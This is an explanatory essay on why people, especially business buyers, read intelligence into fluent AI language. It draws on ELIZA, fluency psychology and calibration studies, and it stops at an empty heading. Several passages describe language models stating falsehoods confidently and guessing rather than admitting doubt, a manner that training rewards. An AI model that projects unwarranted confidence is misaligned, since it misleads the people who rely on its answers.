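# Anthropomorphism and the equation of fluent speech with intelligence in how business leaders judge AI systems

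## Language models, fluency and the people who decide

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as understanding, intention or feeling, to something that is not human. People anthropomorphize animals, storms and cars, and they do so very readily with computer programs that write well. The programs that now write best are language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce language in response to language. Companies buy these systems, connect them to their records and give them work. Somebody in each company has to judge beforehand what a system can do, often with little evidence beyond the quality of its language.

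Suppose the chief operating officer of an insurance company watches a demonstration of an AI system. The officer asks the system to summarise a disputed claim, explain an exclusion clause, draft a reply to an angry customer, propose ways to cut a backlog and suggest why renewals have fallen. Each answer arrives within seconds in clear, courteous English, and all five are good. Afterwards, the officer tells a colleague that the system could run the claims department.

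That remark combines three inferences: that a fluent system understands insurance, that a system that understands insurance is generally able, and that a generally able system can do this job. Any of these can fail while the others hold. A system may explain an exclusion clause well, because its training text contained thousands of similar explanations, and still misapply the clause to a claim with unusual facts. It may understand policy wording and still fail to notice that two claimants sent in the same photograph of a dented door. And a very able system may still be unable to run the department. That takes months of connected work, such as keeping to spending limits, remembering last month's quarrel with a repair firm and knowing when to call a lawyer, and five separate questions don't test it.

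The officer may still be right. Five good answers are some evidence, and current systems do far harder things than summarise a claim. But the judgement is weak because the officer would probably have been just as impressed if two of the five answers had been wrong in ways that only a claims handler would notice. Managers can also make the opposite mistake, and reject a system that would have done the work well because it gave one clumsy or silly answer.

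Fluent language is grammatical, coherent and confident, whether or not its content is correct. (Businesses also use "AI fluency" to mean an employee's skill with AI tools, which is a separate matter.) Intelligence, in the sense that concerns a buyer, is ability across many tasks, so evidence for it has to come from many tasks. Understanding is harder to define. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, observed that people understand one another only "to within acceptable tolerances", and that what counts as acceptable depends on the purpose. On this view, whether a machine understands also depends on the purpose. The officer can then ask whether the system draws the right conclusions from claim files often enough to be trusted with paying claims, which a company can check. Whether language models understand in some fuller sense is disputed.

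*LLMorphism* (Capraro, 2026) gives a plausible reason why people take fluent language as a sign of a mind. For most of human history, open-ended and meaningful language came almost entirely from human speakers, so this inference was seldom wrong. Psychologists have fuller theories of anthropomorphism, but this explanation shows why the habit is useful and why it can mislead people now that machines also produce fluent language. The wording of chatbots adds to the impression of a mind. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted ChatGPT's answers into 17 kinds of human-like behaviour, with examples such as "I think" and "I completely understand". They used older models and chose many of the answers because they contained words like "I" and "you", so their catalogue shows the range of such phrases but not how common they are.

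### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds. In training, developers run the model over huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. A model that predicts the next token well has picked up grammar, tone and the layout of a business letter, along with a great deal of fact and reasoning.

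A language model can be fluent without being accurate because its training text contains far more examples of grammar than of any particular fact. Nearly every sentence demonstrates grammar, but the year in which a small supplier opened its second warehouse may appear once or not at all. When somebody asks for that year, the likeliest continuation is a well-formed sentence with a year in it, and the wrong year reads as well as the right one. Researchers call a plausible false statement of this kind a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that when a model cannot tell incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure in training will lead it to produce some incorrect ones.

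Grading then rewards guessing, because most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right can expect 0.2 points from guessing and zero from admitting ignorance, so guessing always scores better on average. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would have an expected score of 0.2 minus 0.8, or minus 0.6, and guessing would score better only when the chance of being right was above one half. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the leading tests changed so that it no longer penalises uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight of the most widely cited tests, in subjects including mathematics, science and programming, none of which gives credit for expressing doubt.

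After the first round of training, developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and then train the model towards the kind that people prefer, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, these people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so the model learns to produce them. The assured manner that impressed the officer at the demonstration is therefore partly a result of earlier judges' preference for it.

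*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs. The proof does not establish how often errors would occur in a particular setting, such as a claims department. The same paper describes evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, which means that the probability a model gives to an answer roughly matches how often such answers are right. A model can therefore contain a usable signal of doubt even when its prose shows none. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that hallucinations have become less common, according to a press release published by AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Many current systems search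 documents or run calculations before they answer, which ties more of the answer to something outside the model, but a reader cannot tell from fluent prose whether a system has done so.

### ELIZA

In the mid-1960s, Weizenbaum wrote a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that produced passable conversation by a very simple method. He named it ELIZA after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess. Weizenbaum (1966) explains in *ELIZA* that the program scans a typed sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from those parts.

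The sentence "It seems that you hate me" matches a template for "you", followed by any number of words, then "me". The matching rule drops the opening words and puts "hate" into a stock frame, which gives "What makes you think I hate you". Any other words between "you" and "me" would go into the same frame, because the program has no information about what hating is.

A few refinements strengthen the effect. Keywords have ranks, and "everybody" outranks "I", so the sentence "I know everybody laughed at me" can draw the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program uses its alternative replies in turn to delay repetition. When it finds no keyword, it prints a filler such as "Please go on", or sometimes a remark it made earlier from a sentence containing "my" and stored. One of these stored remarks produced the best moment in the conversation that Weizenbaum published. A user who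 has been writing about her father types the single word "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come here. The program had found no keyword and printed a remark left over from near the start, but the reply reads like a therapist's insight. The largest dictionary anyone had tried at that point held about 50 keywords.

The script behind this conversation, DOCTOR, imitates a style of psychotherapy in which the therapist mostly repeats the patient's words. A therapist was a shrewd choice because patients assume that a therapist's questions have a purpose. Weizenbaum pointed out that if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", nobody concludes that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. A year later, he wrote that, apart from the reply about the boyfriend, any continuity readers saw in the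 published conversation was an illusion they had supplied themselves.

There is good evidence that the mechanism worked as described. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, running again on MIT's old time-sharing system with the 1966 script, reproduced the published conversation except in two places. However, *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) compares that conversation with earlier versions from the archives and finds signs that it had been tidied before publication.

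The most famous user was Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched the work for months and knew that ELIZA was a program. After typing a few sentences to it, she asked Weizenbaum to leave the room. Weizenbaum wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that he was startled at how deeply people became involved with DOCTOR, and that short exposures to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston). Psychiatrists pressed for a version they could use with patients. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later described the ELIZA effect as the readiness to read "far more understanding than is warranted" into computer-produced strings of symbols.

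These reports are anecdotes and should be read with care. A person who asks for privacy while typing about private matters may simply dislike being watched. Weizenbaum also helped the illusion along by telling ELIZA's users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of the role. When they did step out of it, the replies quickly got worse. Weizenbaum proposed experiments on what people come to believe about a machine when they know it is one, but never ran them. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that such research was the program's real purpose, and that "delusion" is the wrong word for how users responded. People constantly make sense of incomplete remarks by filling in what the speaker must have meant, and they did the same with ELIZA.

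In passages from his 1976 book that *The Limits of Computation* quotes, Weizenbaum granted that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but held that people still ought not to give them such tasks. This is a moral argument about which work is fit for a machine, so a company could accept or reject it without settling how well any machine performs.

### AI in late 2026, and who decides on it

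ELIZA proves that a program can hold a passable conversation with almost no ability, but it doesn't follow that today's fluent systems have almost none. Current systems are often remarkably capable. By late 2026 AI systems have proved major theorems, and companies use AI agents, which are language models set up to take actions in software as well as answer in text. Anyone who read ELIZA's script could see how little it could do, but nobody can judge a current model's abilities by reading its code.

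It is also uneven, in that systems can perform strongly on some tasks and weakly on others that people would expect to be no harder. According to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described general-purpose models that excelled in complex settings but failed at simple tasks such as counting objects. Particular failures like that one go out of date within months. A system's prose is about equally good on the tasks it handles well and the ones it handles badly, so its answers give a buyer little warning of its weak spots.

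The people who have to judge AI systems for a business hold many different jobs. In a small firm the owner decides. In a large one the board and chief executive usually set the budget and goals, a chief information or technology officer evaluates the system, lawyers and purchasing staff can delay the purchase, and the head of the department that will use the system often has the most influence. Once it is running, line managers decide every day how closely to check its work. Many of these business leaders came up through sales, finance, law or operations and have never built or tested an AI system. They also buy buildings without being engineers, but then they have a surveyor's report and don't have to rely on the building's appearance.

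Weizenbaum anticipated business leaders' position in the 1966 paper. Weizenbaum wrote that people were increasingly making important decisions in response to computer output, and that the person ultimately responsible had to keep judging whether the output was credible, much like someone typing to ELIZA.

Even people in the computer business could mistake a program for a person. Daniel Bobrow's *A Turing Test Passed* describes a vice president at Bolt Beranek and Newman who was in charge of selling the firm's computing service. One Saturday morning the vice president came in hoping to use a computer for a customer demonstration, found a teletype running a version of DOCTOR, and thought it was linked to Bobrow's home. When the vice president asked to use the machine, the program replied, "Why do you ask?", and it answered a remark about possible sales with "Why aren't you sure?". The vice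 president then forgot to end a message with a full stop, so the program stopped replying. Furious, the vice president telephoned Bobrow, got him out of bed and asked, "Why are you being so snotty to me?" Unlike the vice president, an executive at a demonstration today knows that the system is software, as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

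## Why fluent speech makes a speaker seem intelligent

Executives who know that a system is software still judge its answers with habits they formed by judging people. Much of business depends on judging ability from talk, in job interviews, sales pitches and meetings. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how much the way a message is delivered affects such judgements. They usually keep the content the same and change only how easily people can take it in.

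### Ease, truth and competence

Processing fluency is the ease with which a reader or listener understands a message. It depends on the person as well as the message, so an exclusion clause can be easy for an insurance company's chief operating officer to read but hard for most customers. Psychologists explain its effect on judgement in three steps. First, a message that is familiar, simply worded or clearly printed takes little effort to understand. Second, the reader experiences this ease as a vague sense that the message is right, usually without noticing where the feeling comes from. Third, the reader relies on that feeling to answer a hard question, such as whether the statement is true or its author is intelligent, because working out a proper answer would take time and knowledge.

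Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the hard-to-read statements true at about the chance rate and the easy-to-read ones true more often. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation. Repeating a statement, which also makes it easier to process, has a larger effect, averaging about half a standard deviation across 70 studies.

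Simpler wording can also lead readers to judge an author more favourably. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports that 86.4 per cent of 110 Stanford undergraduates polled admitted to having complicated the language of an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent. Oppenheimer then took excerpts from six personal statements for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest entry in the Microsoft Word thesaurus. He also made versions with only a third of those words replaced. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, those with a third of the words replaced averaged −0.17, and those with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

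Replacing words with longer ones by rule can simply produce bad prose, so Oppenheimer also did the reverse, shortening the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract. The 85 students in this experiment rated the writer of the simpler version as more intelligent, at 4.80 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale. Even students who knew that a passage was by Descartes rated his intelligence lower after reading a more complex translation (5.6) than after reading a simple one (6.5).

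Two further experiments changed only how the text looked. When 51 students read the same essay in either a normal typeface or a cramped italic one, the italic version lowered the author's rated intelligence from 4.50 to 4.04. When 27 other students read an essay in either a normal printout or a faint, streaky one from a printer low on toner, the bad printout raised the rating from 4.0 to 5.0. Oppenheimer's explanation is that low toner is easy to recognise, so the students knew why reading was hard and overcorrected for it. A reader who knows that a language model writes smoothly about everything could, in principle, discount its smoothness in the same way, but could also overcorrect and mark down a sound answer for being too polished.

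The five experiments agree, but the evidence is weaker than that agreement suggests. The samples are small and all come from one university. The typeface and Descartes results are statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction. For the overall comparison of the three versions in the first experiment, the paper reports a probability below 0.05, but recalculating it gives about 0.09. The correlation between complexity and rating in that experiment is still significant at the 0.05 level.

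Among specialists, plain writing can even count against the writer. In *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, Armstrong (1980) asked 32 management academics to judge the competence of research from the concluding sections of four journal papers. He used the original passages, easier versions of all four and harder versions of two, all with the same content. Every easier version scored below its original, in one case 3.7 out of 7 compared with 4.3. Armstrong took this as modest support for the view that obscure writing impresses readers. But the two harder versions also scored slightly below the originals, so the academics may simply have preferred the level of difficulty they were used to. Oppenheimer suggests this is because specialists read their own jargon easily and may take its absence as the mark of an outsider.

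Language models do well by either standard. A model writes plainly when asked for a customer letter and uses lawyers' vocabulary when asked for a legal memorandum. Each reader gets the register they find easiest to read and most expect from a competent author.

### Confident lecturers

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly tested whether delivery alone could make a lecture seem good. They introduced an actor to professional audiences as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him speak for an hour on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to Significance magazine, the talk used phrases from a *Scientific American* article but conveyed none of its meaning. Armstrong describes the rest as double talk, contradictions and irrelevant humour, and says that half an hour of discussion followed. The 55 listeners,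 in three groups, included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, and none of them realised that the lecture was nonsense. Significance reports that every questionnaire respondent said Dr Fox had stimulated their thinking, and that 90 per cent found his material well organised.

The experiment cannot separate the effect of delivery from that of status or politeness, because it had no lecture with sound content for comparison and the actor came with an impressive biography. Later experiments varied content and delivery independently. *The Dr. Fox Effect* (Knight, 1977) describes one by Williams and Ware. When the lecturer spoke flatly, students gave lower ratings to lectures with little content, but when the lecturer was highly expressive, their ratings reflected neither how much the lecture covered nor how much they had learned. In a similar experiment with 207 students,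 summarised in Discover magazine, those who saw the expressive lectures also did better on a 26-item test, so lively delivery did more than deceive them.

Peer and Babad (2014), in *The Doctor Fox Research (1973) Rerevisited*, showed the original video to several new samples of students and got favourable ratings every time. They also asked the students whether they thought they had learned anything, which the first researchers had not done. The students did not think they had, and their favourable ratings reported that they had enjoyed the talk. A director who calls a demonstration impressive may likewise be reporting enjoyment, so a colleague who wants to know what the director now believes about the system has to ask separately.

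Shana Carpenter and colleagues (2013) used two videos of a lecture with real content. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke clearly. In the other, she hunched over a podium, stared at her notes and paused awkwardly. Students who saw the confident version believed they had learned more and rated the instructor as more effective, but they did no better on a test.

Witherby and Carpenter (2022), in *The Impact of Lecture Fluency and Technology Fluency on Students' Online Learning*, repeated the comparison with 112 students who watched a 22-minute lecture on their own computers. The instructor did not appear on screen, and the two versions had identical slides and scripts. They differed only in her delivery, which was either confident or marked by awkward pauses, stumbles and frequent "um"s. The students predicted their scores, rated the instructor and took a 20-question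 test. The confident delivery again raised their opinion of the instructor and of their own learning without raising their scores. In a second experiment, poor picture quality had no effect on any of these measures. People may have discounted the bad picture, as Oppenheimer's students discounted low toner, because they could see that it had nothing to do with the speaker.

Carpenter and colleagues had already replicated the effect with longer lectures, different topics and different instructors. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) is the one clear exception. In its three experiments, students wrote down everything they could remember, and those with the fluent lecturer generally both expected to remember more and did remember more. Together, these experiments suggest that a confident manner fairly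 dependably raises an audience's opinion of a speaker but only sometimes helps the audience learn.

### The same words, heard or read

Juliana Schroeder and Nicholas Epley (2015), of the University of Chicago, studied how people judge job candidates. Chicago Booth Review's *When Job Hunting, Pick Up the Phone* (2015) describes five experiments in which the researchers recorded MBA students pitching themselves to employers and had evaluators watch the video, listen to the audio or read a transcript. The evaluators rated how competent, thoughtful and intelligent the candidate was, how much they liked the candidate and how likely they would be to hire him or her, according to *The Sound of Intellect*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science. Those who heard the pitch rated the candidate's intellect higher than those who read the same words, and were more willing to hire. Adding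 video to the audio made no difference.

Listeners may have judged the candidates more intelligent than readers did because transcripts of speech often read badly. To address this, the researchers asked trained actors to read aloud pitches the candidates had written. According to the university's press release on *The sound of intellect* (2015), listeners still thought the candidates more intelligent than readers of the written pitches did. Professional recruiters, some from Fortune 500 companies, also judged candidates more favorably when they heard them. The candidates hadn't expected speaking to help them. Schroeder and Epley suspect that changes in vocal pitch convey a lively mind, and that silent readers don't imagine these changes.

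These experiments compare voice with text and hold the wording fixed, so they provide no evidence that people overrate a well-written email. They are most relevant to voice agents, which are AI systems that hold spoken conversations. If a synthetic voice with natural intonation affects listeners as a human voice does, a manager who tries the same model by telephone and in a chat window will probably think the telephone version is more intelligent. The experiments didn't test this, because the evaluators heard only human speakers. A voice can also lower listeners' opinion of the speaker. In research that Witherby and Carpenter review, students rated a lecturer with a foreign accent as a less effective teacher than a native speaker who gave the same lecture, although they learned as much from both. Computer-generated voices have also influenced students' impressions.

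### How well verbal skill tracks ability

People probably acquired the habit of judging ability from language because the two are related. Oppenheimer cites Charles Spearman's 1904 work for a positive correlation between vocabulary and intelligence. He also cites Pennebaker and King (1999), who found that students who used more long words in their assignments tended to have higher exam grades and higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Both findings are about vocabulary, and neither establishes that smooth delivery goes with intelligence. Oppenheimer's own results look odd beside them, because his readers marked authors down for using long words even though these were a real, if weak, sign of a good student. The readers seem to have judged authors by how easy the text was to read.

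How much people rely on ease of processing when they judge truth appears to depend on experience. *Reversing the Truth Effect* proposes that people treat ease as a sign of truth because the two usually go together. In one of its experiments, easily read statements tended to be false during a training phase, and participants then began to trust such statements less. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The Differential Effects of Fluency*, found the habit harder to reverse when the ease in training came from repetition than when it came from colour. Users of an AI system could presumably learn to ignore its polish, but only if they found out which polished answers were wrong. The training in these experiments was designed to teach participants the new rule, whereas a manager may not learn for months that a report contained an error.

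Simple arithmetic shows why a cue that works for people can fail for language models. Suppose that half the applicants for a job are competent, and that 80 per cent of the competent ones and 40 per cent of the others speak well about the work in an interview. Out of 100 applicants, 40 competent and 20 incompetent ones will speak well, so hearing an applicant speak well raises the chance that they are competent from one in two to two in three.

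Suppose that a language model answers half of a company's questions correctly, and that 99 per cent of its right answers and 97 per cent of its wrong ones are polished. A polished answer then has a 50.5 per cent chance of being right, barely higher than the 50 per cent for all its answers. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time and equally polished, a polished answer would have about a 95 per cent chance of being right. These figures are invented, but they show that a manager can be justified in trusting a fluent system even though its fluency is almost no evidence that its answers are right. The manager needs to know how often the system correctly answers the kind of question being asked.

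### Readers and the calibration gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can tell when a model is right. Their two main experiments had 301 participants, all native English speakers living in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini, a small version of GPT-4o, answered trivia questions.

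The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which readers never saw. For a multiple-choice question, they used the probability the model gave to its chosen letter, relative to the other letters. For a trivia question, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "true". The calibration gap is the difference between the readers' confidence in an answer and the model's internal confidence.

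The researchers measured the gap between each kind of confidence and actual accuracy. They sorted the estimates into bands, found the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more estimates. The resulting error is zero if average confidence matches accuracy in every band. Suppose that readers make 60 estimates averaging 90 per cent, and 60 per cent of those answers are right. They make another 40 estimates averaging 50 per cent, and 45 per cent of those answers are right. The error is 0.6 times 0.30 plus 0.4 times 0.05, or 0.20.

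In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. In the second, the researchers varied the wording of the explanations, and later worked out what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Error in the model's own confidence | Error in readers' confidence, default explanations | Error in readers' confidence, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
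| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

With default explanations, the gap was 0.160 for GPT-3.5 and 0.137 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. For GPT-4o mini it was 0.024. Part of the readers' overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included an unusually large number of questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o mini answered 85 per cent of a broad sample of trivia questions correctly but only 63 per cent of those in the experiment. A reader who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated it even if the explanations had been neutral.

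Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The choice of questions does not explain this so easily, because the models' own confidence did much better on the same questions. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with about 59 or 60 per cent for the readers' confidence. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

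The second experiment, with 179 of the participants, tested how stated confidence and length affected readers' trust. The researchers kept the model's answer but had the model present it in nine ways, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated confidence. Readers trusted responses more when the stated confidence was higher. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none, although the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong.

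This comes close to testing the effect of polish with correctness held fixed, but changing the wording sometimes changed the reasoning too. When GPT-3.5 was told to explain why it was unsure of a correct answer about two carts that collide and stick together, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions. That suggestion gave readers a better reason to distrust the response than the words "not completely sure" did.

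Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model may sound too certain partly because it writes its answer before its explanation. Once the answer is in the text, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. For their experiment, the researchers prompted the model to justify an answer it had already given. An executive who asks a system to explain a recommendation it has just made gets much the same kind of explanation.

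Matching the wording to the model's confidence cut the gap for GPT-3.5 from 0.160 to 0.046, and for PaLM 2 from 0.137 to 0.071. For GPT-4o mini, the readers' error fell below the model's own. Readers also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, passing the test with random pairs 65 to 69 per cent of the time. However, no participant used a system that chose its wording this way, because the researchers got these results by going back to the second experiment and keeping only the judgements in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. They also chose the cut-off points between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average error across all the cut-offs they tried was 0.203, an improvement on 0.264 but a smaller one than in the table. A further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote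 their default explanations to sound more or less sure, gave similar improvements.

All three models are far weaker than the systems that companies buy in late 2026, so the size of the gap is not a reliable guide to those systems. A reader who is 90 per cent confident in the answers of a system that is right 98 per cent of the time is underrating it. The finding that length and confident wording sway readers is more likely to last, because that effect doesn't depend on how good the model is. Participants who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were not clearly better at judging the models' answers on it.

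In the multiple-choice experiments, wording matched to the model's confidence helped participants see which answers were doubtful, but it did not make their own answers more accurate, because they did not know enough to find better ones. Participants answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82 per cent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model had been right in 39 per cent. A claims department that gets "I am not sure" from its AI system therefore gains little unless the message goes to somebody who can check the file.

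## Why people attribute a mind to a machine that talks

Research on processing fluency explains why an easily read answer seems true and its author clever, but not why people treat a program as an author with knowledge, intentions and perhaps feelings. Psychologists have proposed several explanations, which differ on who is most likely to do this and whether knowing that it is a program makes them less likely to.

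### Three causes of anthropomorphism

The best-known theory of anthropomorphism, from *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), traces it to three causes. The first is that knowledge of people comes to mind easily. Everyone learns early what it is like to be a person and uses that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. According to *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, people are more likely to apply it to robots that have a human-like voice or human gestures. The second cause is the wish to predict and control events, which psychologists call effectance motivation. When people need to predict a thing's behaviour but can't see how it works, an explanation based on what it wants or thinks is better than none. The third cause is the wish for company, which makes people who lack social connection more likely to see social qualities in things.

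This theory predicts that a manager with a new AI system will anthropomorphize it. The insurance company's chief operating officer has a claims system that writes like an educated colleague, which makes it easy to compare with a person. The officer can't see how the system reaches its answers, yet has to predict how it will handle next month's claims. Thinking "it gets cautious when the paperwork is incomplete" helps the officer do that, while a file of several billion internal numbers would not. The wish for company probably matters less at work. *A Mind in Intelligent Personal Assistants* argues that people who want company attend mainly to an assistant's apparent feelings. An insurer buys claims software for its apparent thinking.

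Thinking of a machine in human terms can help people predict what it will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program. People can predict the program's next move more easily by supposing that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its code. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and a person can adopt it without believing that the program wants anything. The predictions are good as long as the machine does what a person with those aims would do. An officer who thinks of the claims system as a careful colleague may rightly expect it to follow a written rule. But the officer may also wrongly expect it to remember last week's warning about a dishonest garage, when nobody has given it access to last week's conversations.

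### Social responses from people who know better

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves of Stanford University argued that people are polite to computers, cooperate with them and attribute expertise, humour or aggressiveness to them, even while knowing that computers have no feelings or intentions. Their explanation is that some features of a computer, such as its use of language, trigger social habits that people apply without considering whether they fit.

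This account can explain why Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with ELIZA even though she knew it was a program. It also suggests that politeness to a machine is poor evidence of a mistaken belief about it. A manager who types "please" and "thank you" to an AI system may have an accurate idea of its error rate, even while a colleague who gives it curt orders greatly overestimates its abilities.

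The theory also predicts that reminding people that they are dealing with software will have little effect, because the habit does not depend on their believing otherwise. *The Embodied Hijack* provides some support for this, reviewing findings that people keep attributing mental states to artificial systems after researchers tell them what the systems are. Users attribute beliefs and goals even to systems that they acknowledge have none. These attributions are most robust when a system produces language and responds to what the user does, as a chatbot does in every exchange.

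### Competence and feelings

Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found in 2007 that people judge other minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency covers capacities such as planning, self-control and communication, and does not refer here to AI agents. Experience covers capacities such as pain, pleasure and hunger. People usually credit a baby with a lot of experience and little agency, and a language model with the reverse.

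In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 adults in the United States to rate ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as knowing, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, hope and happiness. The ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience, and a statistical analysis sorted the states into the same two groups.

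For business decisions, the intelligence ratings matter more. An officer who suspects that the claims system has feelings may hesitate to correct or replace it. One who overestimates its competence may let it pay claims it can't assess, and one who underestimates it may pay people to do work it would do better. A person can make either kind of mistake without the other, for example by regarding a system as an unfeeling machine but still trusting it far too much.

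The numbers in such surveys depend heavily on the question. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, about everyday subjects such as food. On five-point scales, 90 per cent then rated the chatbot intelligent or somewhat intelligent, and 75 per cent rated it conscious. In Colombatto's experiment, by contrast, 43 per cent of participants gave ChatGPT the lowest possible score for consciousness, and half gave it 6 or less out of 100.

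The rating scales may have suggested qualities that participants would not have thought of themselves. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked the same 1,100 people, who came from different countries, to describe in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent how well it understood their point of view, and 22 per cent the speed of its replies. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. People who rate a chatbot as "conscious" may mean little more than that it conversed well.

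### Names, voices and warmth

Designers control many of the features that make a system seem human. They can give it a name and a face, let it call itself "I", add a voice, slow its replies to human typing speed, and make it friendly. Experiments have tested most of these features, though often several at a time.

A human name seems to combine with other features to affect how human people find a chatbot. In an experiment by Theo Araujo that Freire and colleagues review, people found a chatbot more human when it had a human name, informal language and conversational manners than when it presented itself as a machine. Araujo changed all these features together, so the results don't isolate the effect of the name. Another experiment in the review, by Park and colleagues, suggests that such features interact. Language expressing shared feeling made a chatbot seem more human when it had identified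 itself as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name.

Chatbots' constant use of the word "I" is an obvious possible reason people attribute minds to them. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted signs of personhood in GPT-4o's conversations and found first-person pronouns so much more common than the others that they had to be plotted separately. But Cohn and colleagues, also in Freire's review, found that replacing "the system" with "I" did not raise anthropomorphism overall. It had small effects on how accurate and how risky the system seemed, and the direction of these effects sometimes varied with context.

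The evidence for voice is stronger and comes mostly from cars. Waytz, Heafner and Epley gave an autonomous vehicle a name, a gender and a voice, and people trusted it more than the same vehicle without them. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* presents this as a sign of how subtle the human touches can be. But the study again combined voice with other features, so it can't isolate the effect of voice. With chatbots, the best-documented effect of voice is on attachment. While testing GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI noticed users telling the model things like "This is our last day together".

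In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested four versions of a chatbot with 2,400 people in six countries, varying two sets of features. The human-like design had a local first name (Alex in English), a human emoji for a portrait, informal language and replies that arrived at varying speeds, as a person's would. The plain design had a robot emoji and gave neutral replies promptly. The researchers also made each design either sociable, with warmth and follow-up questions, or factual.

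On a five-point scale of human-likeness, the design features alone added 0.20 points, sociability alone added 0.18, and the two together added 0.39. These figures do not separate the delay's effect from that of the other design features. None of the changes had a significant effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious the chatbot seemed.

### The experiment on warmth and competence

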